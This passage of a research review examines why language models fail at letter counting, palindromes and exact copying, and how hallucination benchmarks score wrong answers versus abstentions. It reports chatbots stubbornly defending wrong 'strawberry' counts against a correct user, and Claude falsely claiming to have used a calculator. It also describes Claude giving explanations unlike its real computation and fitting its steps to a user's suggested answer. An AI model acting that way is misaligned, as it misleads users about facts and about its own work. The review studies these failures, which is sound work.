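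The other comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning mode. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on most tasks, but its recorded average was zero reasoning tokens, so turning the mode on may have changed nothing. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 95.0% with no examples and 85.0% with four, but 14.8% of its replies with four examples were errors with no usable answer, so nearly all of the verdicts it did give were right. Qwen3.6-27B had no such failures.

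GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that always reasons, did best on palindromes, with 98.8% correct without examples and 99.4% with four, or about five errors in 800 strings. It beat several larger models, so size alone doesn't determine the result. Within the Qwen3.5 family, however, accuracy on string length with four examples rose with size, from 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter version to 88.0% for the 9-billion one and 95.8% for the 27-billion one.

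Every model did poorly at extracting text by position. The task gives two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words and asks for the exact text between them. GPT-OSS-20B got 6.75% right with four examples and 7.4% with none, and no other model got above 1% in either mode with four examples. The English documents average 2,128 characters, and the model has to locate each position among tokens of different lengths. Checking a long palindrome poses the same kind of problem, because the model must find two letters at equal distances from the ends. A model that scores well on single words may therefore still be unable to check a long palindrome like "2002".

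### Why the small models lean towards no

The anecdotes from 2023 and 2024 mostly involve a false or unjustified "yes", but the open models in SyntaxBench tend to answer "no" wrongly. One difference is whether the context suggests an answer. Weinberger asked ChatGPT to confirm that a text was a palindrome, and Ferreiro's model was judging sentences it had just offered as pangrams, whereas SyntaxBench gives only a word. Its general list has 236,736 English words and its list of English palindromes has 229, or about one per thousand. For a word with no other clue, "no" is therefore nearly always the right guess, but it is right only half the time in a test where half the strings are palindromes.

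Zimmerman and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that models accept strings resembling famous palindromes and reject unfamiliar ones. The results on random strings are evidence against this being the full explanation. With four examples and no reasoning, Qwen3.5-2B scored 72.0% on English words but 94.8% on random strings. Half of the random strings were palindromes, so it must have accepted at least 89% of those, even if it made no errors on the rest. Nobody has written about these palindromes, yet the model recognised them far more often than it recognised palindromic English words without examples.

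Letter visibility fits these results better. Random strings break into shorter tokens than English words do, so more of their letters reach the model separately. Perhaps a model compares letters when it has access to them and otherwise gives the likelier answer, which is "no" for a bare word and "yes" for a text presented as a palindrome. This would explain both the anecdotes and the test results, but no one has tested it by giving the same model the same strings with and without a leading question.

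The high rejection rates also don't show that the models compare every letter. Larni and colleagues describe the non-palindromes as ordinary English words and random strings, and mention no near misses. The first and last letters of a random string match only 1 time in 26, so a model that compared just those two letters would correctly reject about 96% of random strings. It would also wrongly accept "A man, a plan, a camel: Panama". So Gemma4-31B's perfect true-negative rate on English words doesn't show that it would reject a palindrome with one letter changed near the middle.

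SyntaxBench also includes no frontier models, the most capable ones available, and uses one fixed English prompt for each task. It doesn't measure confidence. For palindromes, models had to answer "yes" or "no" in a set format, so they couldn't express doubt or abstain. The results therefore don't show which wrong answers a model would have hedged in ordinary conversation.

### How much tokenization explains

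Larni and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to tokens. Random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English words. Of 197 comparisons of the same model on both kinds of string, 25 showed a statistically significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If unfamiliar text were the main difficulty, the English words should have been easier. However, the other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

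Gemma4-31B counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". It counted 14 in "verisimilarly", which has 13 and is split into "ver", "isim" and "ilarly". Across the models without reasoning mode, accuracy at counting characters in English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens.

That last result fits the explanation less neatly than it first seems to. The models counted letters best in words that are a single token, even though a single token hides all of a word's letters. They may have learned the lengths of common words as facts. Words with many tokens also tend to be long, which makes their letters harder to count anyway. The comparison between random and English strings is stronger evidence because the strings are the same length.

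Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, tried to separate the effect of a string's length from the effect of its tokens. They sampled 175,000 strings from ordinary text, with equal coverage of every length from 4 to 10 characters, and asked seven models from 2024 or earlier four kinds of question about them. On average, the models were right 77.3% of the time when counting occurrences of one letter and 48.0% of the time when counting how many different letters a string has. They did worse with positions, scoring 43.6% on where a letter first appears and 32.4% on where it last appears. GPT-4o was the best overall, but it found the last position only 63.1% of the time.

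For each question, Uzan and Pinter computed how strongly correctness went along with various properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that accuracy falls as the property grows. The averages across the seven models were:

| Property | Counting one letter | Finding its first position |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| The right answer itself | −0.31 | −0.31 |
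| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average characters per token | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | −0.23 |

The number of tokens in a word hardly affects how well models count letters or find their positions. In letter counting, the true count matters most, so a word with three r's is harder than a word with one, and the models tended to count too low. In position tasks, models make more errors when the token containing the letter is long. For GPT-4o, the strongest model, token length was the property most closely related to errors on both position tasks. Checking a palindrome depends on letter positions, so long tokens should affect it more than they affect letter counting, though CharBench has no palindrome task to confirm this.

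Even the strongest of these average correlations leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also come only from comparing words within models that use tokens, where some letters are hidden from the model in nearly every word in the sample. Tokenization as a whole could therefore cause much of the trouble even if the number of tokens in a word has little effect. Testing this requires changing the model's input.

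*Byte Language Models* (2026) does so with models that read text as bytes, the basic units of computer storage, in which each English letter is separate. It compares them with token-based models on CUTE, a set of spelling and letter-editing tasks. Across five pairs of models, the byte-based ones scored 99% or higher on every task in this table:

| Task | Token-based models | Byte-based models |
|---|---|---|
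| Spelling a word | 51.7–81.8% | 99.8–100% |
| Spelling a random string | 99.0–99.8% | 99.0–100% |
| Deciding whether a word contains a letter | 67.2–78.6% | 99.2–100% |
| Deleting a letter | 24.1–41.1% | 99.2–100% |
| Swapping letters | 3.2–18.0% | 99.5–100% |

The token-based models could spell random strings almost perfectly, but not ordinary words. This matches SyntaxBench, where models also did better on random strings, and is strong evidence that tokens cause these spelling and editing errors. It doesn't conflict with CharBench, whose models all use tokens. It is unclear whether reading bytes would help as much with palindromes, since checking a palindrome means comparing many pairs of letters instead of editing one or two.

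Rabe and colleagues found that models that read tokens still had some difficulties with letters even when given each token's spelling. They trained two small models, each with about 0.9 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. In one, the list of numbers that represents each token also encoded its first 16 bytes in order. On the researchers' own test, that model scored 27.4% on counting letters, compared with 12.6% for the other, and 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position, compared with 10.3%.

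Both models scored 0% in 100 attempts at writing words backwards. Given "wheat", they repeated "wheat" instead of writing "taehw". Information about spelling doubled the counting score but did not improve reversal, which is closely related to checking a palindrome. The models were very small, and even the better counting score was low, so we can't tell how a large model would do with the same change. Still, the result shows that supplying the letters is not always enough, because a model must also learn how to use them.

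Smaller models sometimes don't count letters at all. On a letter-counting task in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. The models may still encode spelling despite these scores, since earlier work cited by Uzan and Pinter recovered spellings from token representations.

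### The strawberry question and its variants

Counting the r's in "strawberry" became the best-known example in August 2024. The word has three, but several chatbots answered two, and some defended that answer when users corrected them. In one exchange, which Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) took from the magazine *Inc*, the user spelled out the word and counted three r's. The chatbot replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" to make it look that way, and repeated that there were two.

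The novelist John Scalzi reported that one chatbot accepted the correct number, then gave the wrong answer when he asked again in the same conversation. A reader of Language Log got GPT-3.5 to accept any number of r's up to seven by raising the count one at a time. Another reader found the correct answer in one of Gemini's alternative drafts, while its main reply gave the count as two. None of them recorded how often each answer came up, so their reports show that the errors occurred but not how common they were.

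Tokenization alone doesn't make the r's in "strawberry" hard to count. A model that had learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two would only have to add three small numbers. A reader reported correct answers for "raspberry" and "loganberry". On CharBench, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 89.5% of cases, and letter counting was the easiest of the four tasks for every model. The "strawberry" answer was so embarrassing partly because the same chatbots got most such questions right.

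By late 2025, leading models answered the original question correctly when asked directly, but Rabe and colleagues collected cases in which small changes to it still produced errors. Their screenshots from 16 November 2025 include failures by ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5. Gemini failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. Other examples use made-up or misspelled words, so a memorized fact about a familiar word can't supply the right answer.

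They also argue that developers deliberately trained recent models to answer the "strawberry" question, citing screenshots from 7 January 2026. Such training would produce models that answer the original question correctly but fail on close variants. The same pattern could also arise without deliberate training, because thousands of web pages about the mistake now give the right answer. Either way, the original question no longer tests whether a model can count. The same objection applies to Healy's "blueberry" question.

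Rabe and colleagues say they selected their variants from a few attempts to trip up the models and that such failures were not hard to find, but this doesn't show how common the failures are. To estimate an error rate, a researcher would have to choose the misspelled words by a fixed rule before seeing any answers and report every result, including the correct ones. CharBench shows that this is practical, because a program can put any word into a question template and compute the answer.

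### Exact checks on frontier models

Larger models can still fail on very short strings. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong. The parity is even because the string has two 1s. The model also failed to determine whether a short string of brackets was balanced, which can be checked from the string alone.

Sato uses such failures to define a zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. A model that makes even one parity error on a five-digit string has a horizon of at most four for that task. This measure is much stricter than accuracy, because a model could answer 99% of long strings correctly and still have a short horizon after one error on a short string. In Sato's tests of Qwen2.5 models, the horizon correlated with accuracy, but the two differed in detail.

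The strictness is useful where a single wrong verdict matters, but it makes the measure computationally demanding. There are 32 strings of five binary digits and 1,024 of ten. With 26 letters there are nearly 12 million five-letter strings, so testing whether a model can correctly judge each one as a palindrome or not would take a lot of computation even at that length. Sato describes methods that speed up the calculation by up to tenfold. For strings of letters, that extends the test by less than one character, because each added letter multiplies the number of strings by 26. The horizon also depends on which error comes first, so it is a poor guide to how errors are distributed among longer strings.

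Checking a palindrome also depends on exact copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests this ability in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, using 1,000-letter strings of a's and b's. Each string starts as a random block of 4 to 10 letters, repeated to full length. A program then flips each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. The string still nearly repeats itself, so a model that continues the pattern instead of copying the original will miss the flipped letters.

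In these strings, as in near misses, a small exception breaks an obvious pattern. But Gemini ran at its low thinking level and Qwen ran with thinking turned off, so their difficulties don't show that they would fail with more time to write out steps. These difficulties matter most for users who ask for a quick answer, or whose chatbot skips reasoning when a question looks easy.

Tests of copying and parity do not give a true-positive or true-negative rate for palindromes. SyntaxBench gives both, but only for open models of moderate size and apparently without near misses. The frontier results therefore show that strong models can fail at simple exact checks, but not how often one would accept the camel version of the Panama sentence or reject an unfamiliar palindrome.

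## What models represent inside about letters and about their own knowledge

A model that wrongly rejects a palindrome may have no information about the letters, or it may have the information and not use it. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers distinguish them by examining the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

For each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the last layer's activation at the final token. An activation can hold a lot of information about the text so far, but a single number in it rarely has an obvious meaning.

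### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To probe for letter counts, they run the model on thousands of words, save an activation for each and label it with the true count. The usual probe is linear, which means that it only multiplies and adds:

z = W × h

Here h is the activation and W is a table of learned weights with one row for each possible count. The result, z, contains a score for each count, and the probe outputs the count with the highest score. The researchers then test the probe on words that were not in its training data.

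If the probe succeeds, the activation contains enough information to predict the property, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be relying on some other clue. If words with more e's are usually longer, for example, a probe can predict the number of e's well from word length alone. A failure is also inconclusive, since the information may be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

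An intervention changes an activation and records what happens to the output. The most common kind is activation patching, which needs two similar prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study of small models that mostly failed to count letters, pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with "The number of a's in ada is". The right answers are 1 and 2. The researchers save an activation from the "apple" prompt, run the "ada" prompt and put the saved activation in the matching place. If the model now leans towards 1, that activation affects the count. They score the effect as

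Restoration = (Δ after patching − Δ for "ada") / (Δ for "apple" − Δ for "ada")

Δ is the model's raw score for the answer 1 minus its average raw score for the two main alternatives. If Δ is 2 for "apple", −1 for "ada" and 0.5 after patching, the restoration is 1.5/3, or 50%. A negative restoration means the patch pushed the model further from the answer 1.

Patching can also mislead, because any large change may disrupt the model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how models plan rhymes, shows how to check for this. Patching in the activation of a different rhyme word made Gemma-3-27B rhyme with the new word in up to 96 of 100 runs on one prompt. Patching in zeros, or an activation from another prompt, almost never did, so the effect came from the particular word rather than disruption.

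The two methods also work together. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, changed activations only along the one direction that a probe had found. If this changes the output, the model is sensitive to the property that the probe reads, which the probe's accuracy cannot show.

### Letter counts that the answers don't show

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* covers the base and assistant versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' answers were close to chance, but in most layers of all 12 models, a probe at the last token of the word found the right count more than 80% of the time, on words that were not in its training data. Probes could also read the count when the model's answer was wrong.

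In Qwen2.5-3B, probes that counted letters within a single token were right more than 90% of the time in the early layers. Accuracy for the whole word was still above 80% at the word's last token, but it stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. This suggests that some of the information about letter counts is lost by that point, though much of it remains.

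To find where the answers go wrong, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. On prompts that the models got wrong, the wrong answer pulled ahead of the right one mostly in the last two layers. The final layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of its usual answer, "1", by about 30%, compared with a rise of about 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers conclude that a few late components suppress the correct count, and they report the same pattern in the larger models and the assistant versions.

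"Suppress" is a strong word for this measurement. Whenever a model answers wrongly, a gap must open somewhere between the probability of the wrong answer and that of the right one. The gap also grows if "1" gains probability while the right count had little probability all along. Patching gives some separate support for suppression. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, one of the attention heads, which work in parallel, had a restoration of about −10% to −15%. No head stood out as carrying letter information forward. A more direct test would disable the late components and check whether the model then counts correctly.

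The probe results also have a weakness. As a control, researchers often train the same probe on random labels to find out how much it can memorise. This study skipped that control because no word appeared in both training and testing. That rules out memorised words, but a probe that relies on word length would still work on new words.

### Information stored with the word

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Character Information in Language Models*. They sampled their counting questions by the true count, and because a word needs to be fairly long to contain a letter three times, length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time. Always guessing the most common count would have been right 31.1% of the time. Their probes beat the best prediction from simple clues like length in only 2 of 16 models.

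Matching the words for length left other clues to the count. One was the letter asked about, since about half of the questions with the answer 3 were about e. Another was the number of repeated letters, since a word without any can only have a count of one. After Acharya and colleagues removed these clues too, the best simple prediction scored 40.4%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points.

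The models encode some information about letter counts, but less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* also sampled words by count, so word length may account for part of its 80% accuracy. But it trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe couldn't predict the count from the choice of letter.

Acharya and colleagues wanted to separate what a model stores with a word from what appears only when someone asks about it. They tested 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on common English words of three to nine letters. Each word appeared in a question, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", and in a neutral sentence, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." A model's representation of a token depends only on that token and the text before it, so the representation of "cat" in the neutral sentence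 can't reflect any question about its letters.

The table gives averages over the 16 models, with no worked examples in the prompt. The simple clues are facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains, without their order. The other columns show how many percentage points the probe gained over those clues:

| Property | Simple clues alone | At the word, neutral sentence | At the end of the neutral sentence | At the end of the question |
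|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7% | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
| Word length | 36.3% | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

Every model stored the first three properties with the word, even though the sentence didn't require them. Most of this information is already in the embedding, the fixed list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. For the last letter, the embedding accounts for 73% of the gain. By contrast, the probe could hardly read word length at the word itself, but could read it after the question about length.

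The information at the end of the question grew reliably with model size, but the information stored at the word did not. The growth came in the second half of the layers. For the last letter, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a gain of 25.7 points at the end of the question and 30.7 at the word. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had a gain of 43.4 points at the end of the question and 34.4 at the word.

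If the model only retrieved the stored letter, the end of the question shouldn't hold more information about it than the word does. Larger models may compute something extra, combine information from several tokens, or put the letter into a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Acharya and colleagues leave this open. They made no interventions, so they don't claim that the models use either kind of information.

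Checking a palindrome starts with the first and last letters, and all 16 models stored both for common words. Detecting a near miss such as "A man, a plan, a camel: Panama" requires the inner letters. Acharya and colleagues cite work by Hiraoka and Inui, who found that the embedding only partly encodes letters after the first and that later layers reconstruct them. A model that accepts the camel version may lack an inner letter, may have all the letters but never compare them, or may compare them and then revert to a habitual answer in the last layers. Spelling out the phrase would help with a missing letter but might not prevent a habitual answer.

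### Right answers behind wrong ones

The same gap between activations and answers appears outside spelling. *RepProbe* (2026) tested a video-input model on counting repeated actions, with answers from 1 to 20. A linear probe trained on 1,000 labelled clips read the count far more accurately than the model reported it. The probe used the same activation from which the model computes its answer, so the count was still present at that point. The model's answers clustered on a few numbers, much as Qwen's letter counts clustered on 1.

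Probes can also find the correct result of a sum that the model gets wrong, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). The main objection, which the study itself raises, is that the activation also contains the two numbers being added, so the probe may have learned to add them. Acharya and colleagues cite a later paper by Grewal in which a probe given only the input did nearly as well on arithmetic as one given the model's activations. A correct answer from the probe is therefore weak evidence that the model had worked it out.

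The size of such a gap is also hard to interpret. In the repaired counting task, the probes scored roughly 10 to 15 points higher than the models' own answers, regardless of model size. But the probes were trained on hundreds of labelled examples, while the models had three in the prompt. The gap may shrink if a model gets more exposure to the format.

Researchers use the same technique to look for a representation of truth. They collect true and false statements, save the model's activation at the end of each one, and train a probe to separate the two groups. A probe that worked on any subject could flag confident errors without a reference work. But it may learn to detect topic or wording instead, if either correlates with truth in the training set. Researchers therefore need to test it on topics outside that set, just as they need to test a letter probe on new words.

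Two papers that Acharya and colleagues cite show how such a probe could fail. Sahoo and others' probe perfectly separated two modes of reasoning, but its accuracy fell to chance once they removed differences in format. Yu and others propose that probes at the answer position track the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. A truth probe that did this would measure which answer the model favors, so it would miss the model's most confident errors. Gekhman and others do find factual knowledge that models fail to express, but finding a general marker of truth would take much more than reading the right answer to one kind of question.

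### Familiar names and invented answers

Researchers can also study how a model comes to answer or abstain, rather than what it has stored about a fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The researchers used a replacement model, a copy in which 30 million units that are easier to interpret, called features, take over part of the computation. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a request for a capital city. The researchers map which features strengthen or weaken which others, then test the map by changing features in the original model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

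Researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model had no information about. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Tracing the model's internal computation showed that a group of "can't answer" features led to the apology. The chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names add to the effect.

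In the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers weaken the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

This default can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. Weakening the known-answer features enough made Claude decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of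 the study's authors, Claude declined without any features being weakened.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit this explanation. Claude guessed a paper from his field, so it knew something about him but not the fact in question, and general familiarity was enough to switch off the refusal. This could help explain why models invent references for well-known authors, which the theory of rare facts does not predict.

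The evidence for this mechanism is causal but narrow. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

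*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) makes this result more credible by finding something similar with a different method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features with only a few active at a time. It found directions that signal whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Pushing activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about known subjects, or invent facts about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The directions came from the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to use an existing signal of familiarity to decide when to refuse. The directions also disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about a subject to the end of the prompt.

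That study tested Gemma 2 2B in English only. An informal follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that steering also works in other languages, including Arabic, where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A forum post is weak evidence, but the example illustrates how a model can have a signal that a name is familiar and still get the associated fact wrong.

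### When the explanation differs from the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens.

The tracing found a different method. One set of features estimated the sum at around 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. Together they gave 95, and no step corresponded to carrying the 1. This mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever internal steps gave the right answers in training.

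A reader could not have noticed this mismatch, because the explanation describes a valid way to add that gives the same result. In another example, Claude's explanation was obviously false. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The tracing showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method is too incomplete to rule one out.

Steps written before the answer can mislead as well. In one version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have calculated by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's steps changed to fit it. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Claude found 8 regardless of the answer the user suggested, and the tracing confirmed that it had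 computed the root.

These are a few prompts on one model from 2024, chosen because the tracing worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model's explanation differs from its computation. They do show that a chatbot generates "I checked each letter" like any other text, not as a record of what it did. If the sentence comes after the verdict, it can't have contributed to that verdict.

A written list of letter pairs is more useful because the model can use the letters it has already written when it computes the verdict, and a reader can check every pair. But as the cosine example shows, a model may write steps to suit an answer the user has suggested. One way to test whether the verdict depends on the list is to change a pair, let the model continue from there and see whether the verdict changes.

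## Factual question sets that separate wrong answers from abstentions

When Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write, it answered a question it should have declined. Tracing such cases one at a time doesn't show how common they are. To measure this, researchers ask a model thousands of short factual questions and grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

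Every question needs one undisputed answer, usually a name, date or number, so that the grader doesn't have to choose between opinions. When abstentions are graded separately from wrong answers, two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how many false answers they give.

### SimpleQA and the effect of a small penalty

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a widely used question set of this kind. People wrote the questions, and a ChatGPT model grades each response against a reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or websites give conflicting answers. These faults hardly matter for a model that gets a quarter of the questions right. But if a model answers every question and gets 95% right, more than half of its apparent errors could come from faulty questions.

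In their 2025 post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety and performance document published with the model, which lists GPT-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |

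On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points. For every 100 questions, it gave 2 more right answers than its successor and 49 more wrong ones. Taking points off for errors quickly reverses the ranking:

| Points lost per wrong answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini, score per 100 questions | o4-mini, score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |

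The two models tie at a penalty of 2/49, or about 0.04 points, per wrong answer, and any larger penalty puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. Per 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 99 and GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48. If both models did equally well on those 48, o4-mini's 51 extra attempts produced 2 right answers and 49 wrong ones, a success rate of 4%.

The models probably don't know exactly the same facts, so the 4% is only a rough guide. OpenAI also chose this pair to support its argument about grading. Still, the 49-point gap in error rates is far too large for a few faulty questions to explain. Both models were also so weak that, at a penalty of 1, a program that declined every question would beat them with a score of zero.

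According to Kalai and colleagues, some models were already scoring close to 100% on tests like SimpleQA by the time of the post. Those models could presumably search the web, since the two small models scored below 25%. Once several models score near 100% on a test, the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

### A harder test with a penalty built in

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a harder test that deducts points for wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models get no documents or web search, so they have to answer from what they learned in training.

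GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications, removed or rewrote unclear ones, and filtered out those that were too similar or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised question asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified was dropped because it tested knowledge of a source rather than of the subject.

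The prompt tells the model to give only the answer and to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the response, with "partly correct" as an option besides the three usual grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

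The test reports accuracy and two other measures:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so under the penalty formula from Kalai and colleagues, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The prompt doesn't state this penalty, so a model has to set its own confidence threshold for answering.

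### Three denominators for wrong answers

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because it leaves out the questions that the model got right, it differs from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong.

Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, answers 9 wrongly and declines 1. Its hallucination rate is 9/10, or 90%. Another model gets 10 right, answers 45 wrongly and declines 45. Its rate is 45/90, or 50%, even though it gave five times as many false answers.

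TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that Google model, and explained that the model nearly always makes up an answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct one. Someone who saw only the number could easily conclude that 91% of the model's answers are false.

A user who has just received an answer needs yet another figure, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The results from the test's launch in November 2025 show how far these measures can diverge. The accuracy and hallucination rates below are published figures. The other columns mostly follow from them, so they are approximate, and the share of given answers ignores partly correct ones:

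| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, yet the answers it gave were wrong slightly more often. It declined to answer many more questions and answered far fewer correctly. On these questions, Haiku is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid false statements, but an answer it gives is no more likely to be correct than one from GPT-5.

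The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 40, which gives a rate of 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though it still gives 20 wrong answers.

Something similar may explain part of the high hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, which topped the test soon after launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives it a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. It therefore answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and its share of false answers was about the same as Grok 4's. But its hallucination rate works out at about 85%, compared with 64% for Grok 4, because the rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro had fewer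 of those.

### Standings in late 2026

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, half the original number. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower than before because the easier questions were removed, not because the models have become worse.

Removing easy questions lowers accuracy and net score but may not change the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 20, and a new version of the set drops 50 of the questions it got right. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 40% and its net score from 60 to 20. Its hallucination rate stays at 33%, because that rate covers only the questions the model got wrong or declined.

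Even on the harder set, scores are far above those of 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score at the 2025 launch was 4.8. Carbon and Fable 5.1 reach their scores in very different ways:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | 22% |
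| Declined or partly correct | about 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

The approximate figures were calculated from the published ones. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model listed, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point. At that penalty, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56, which is a tie given the rounding.

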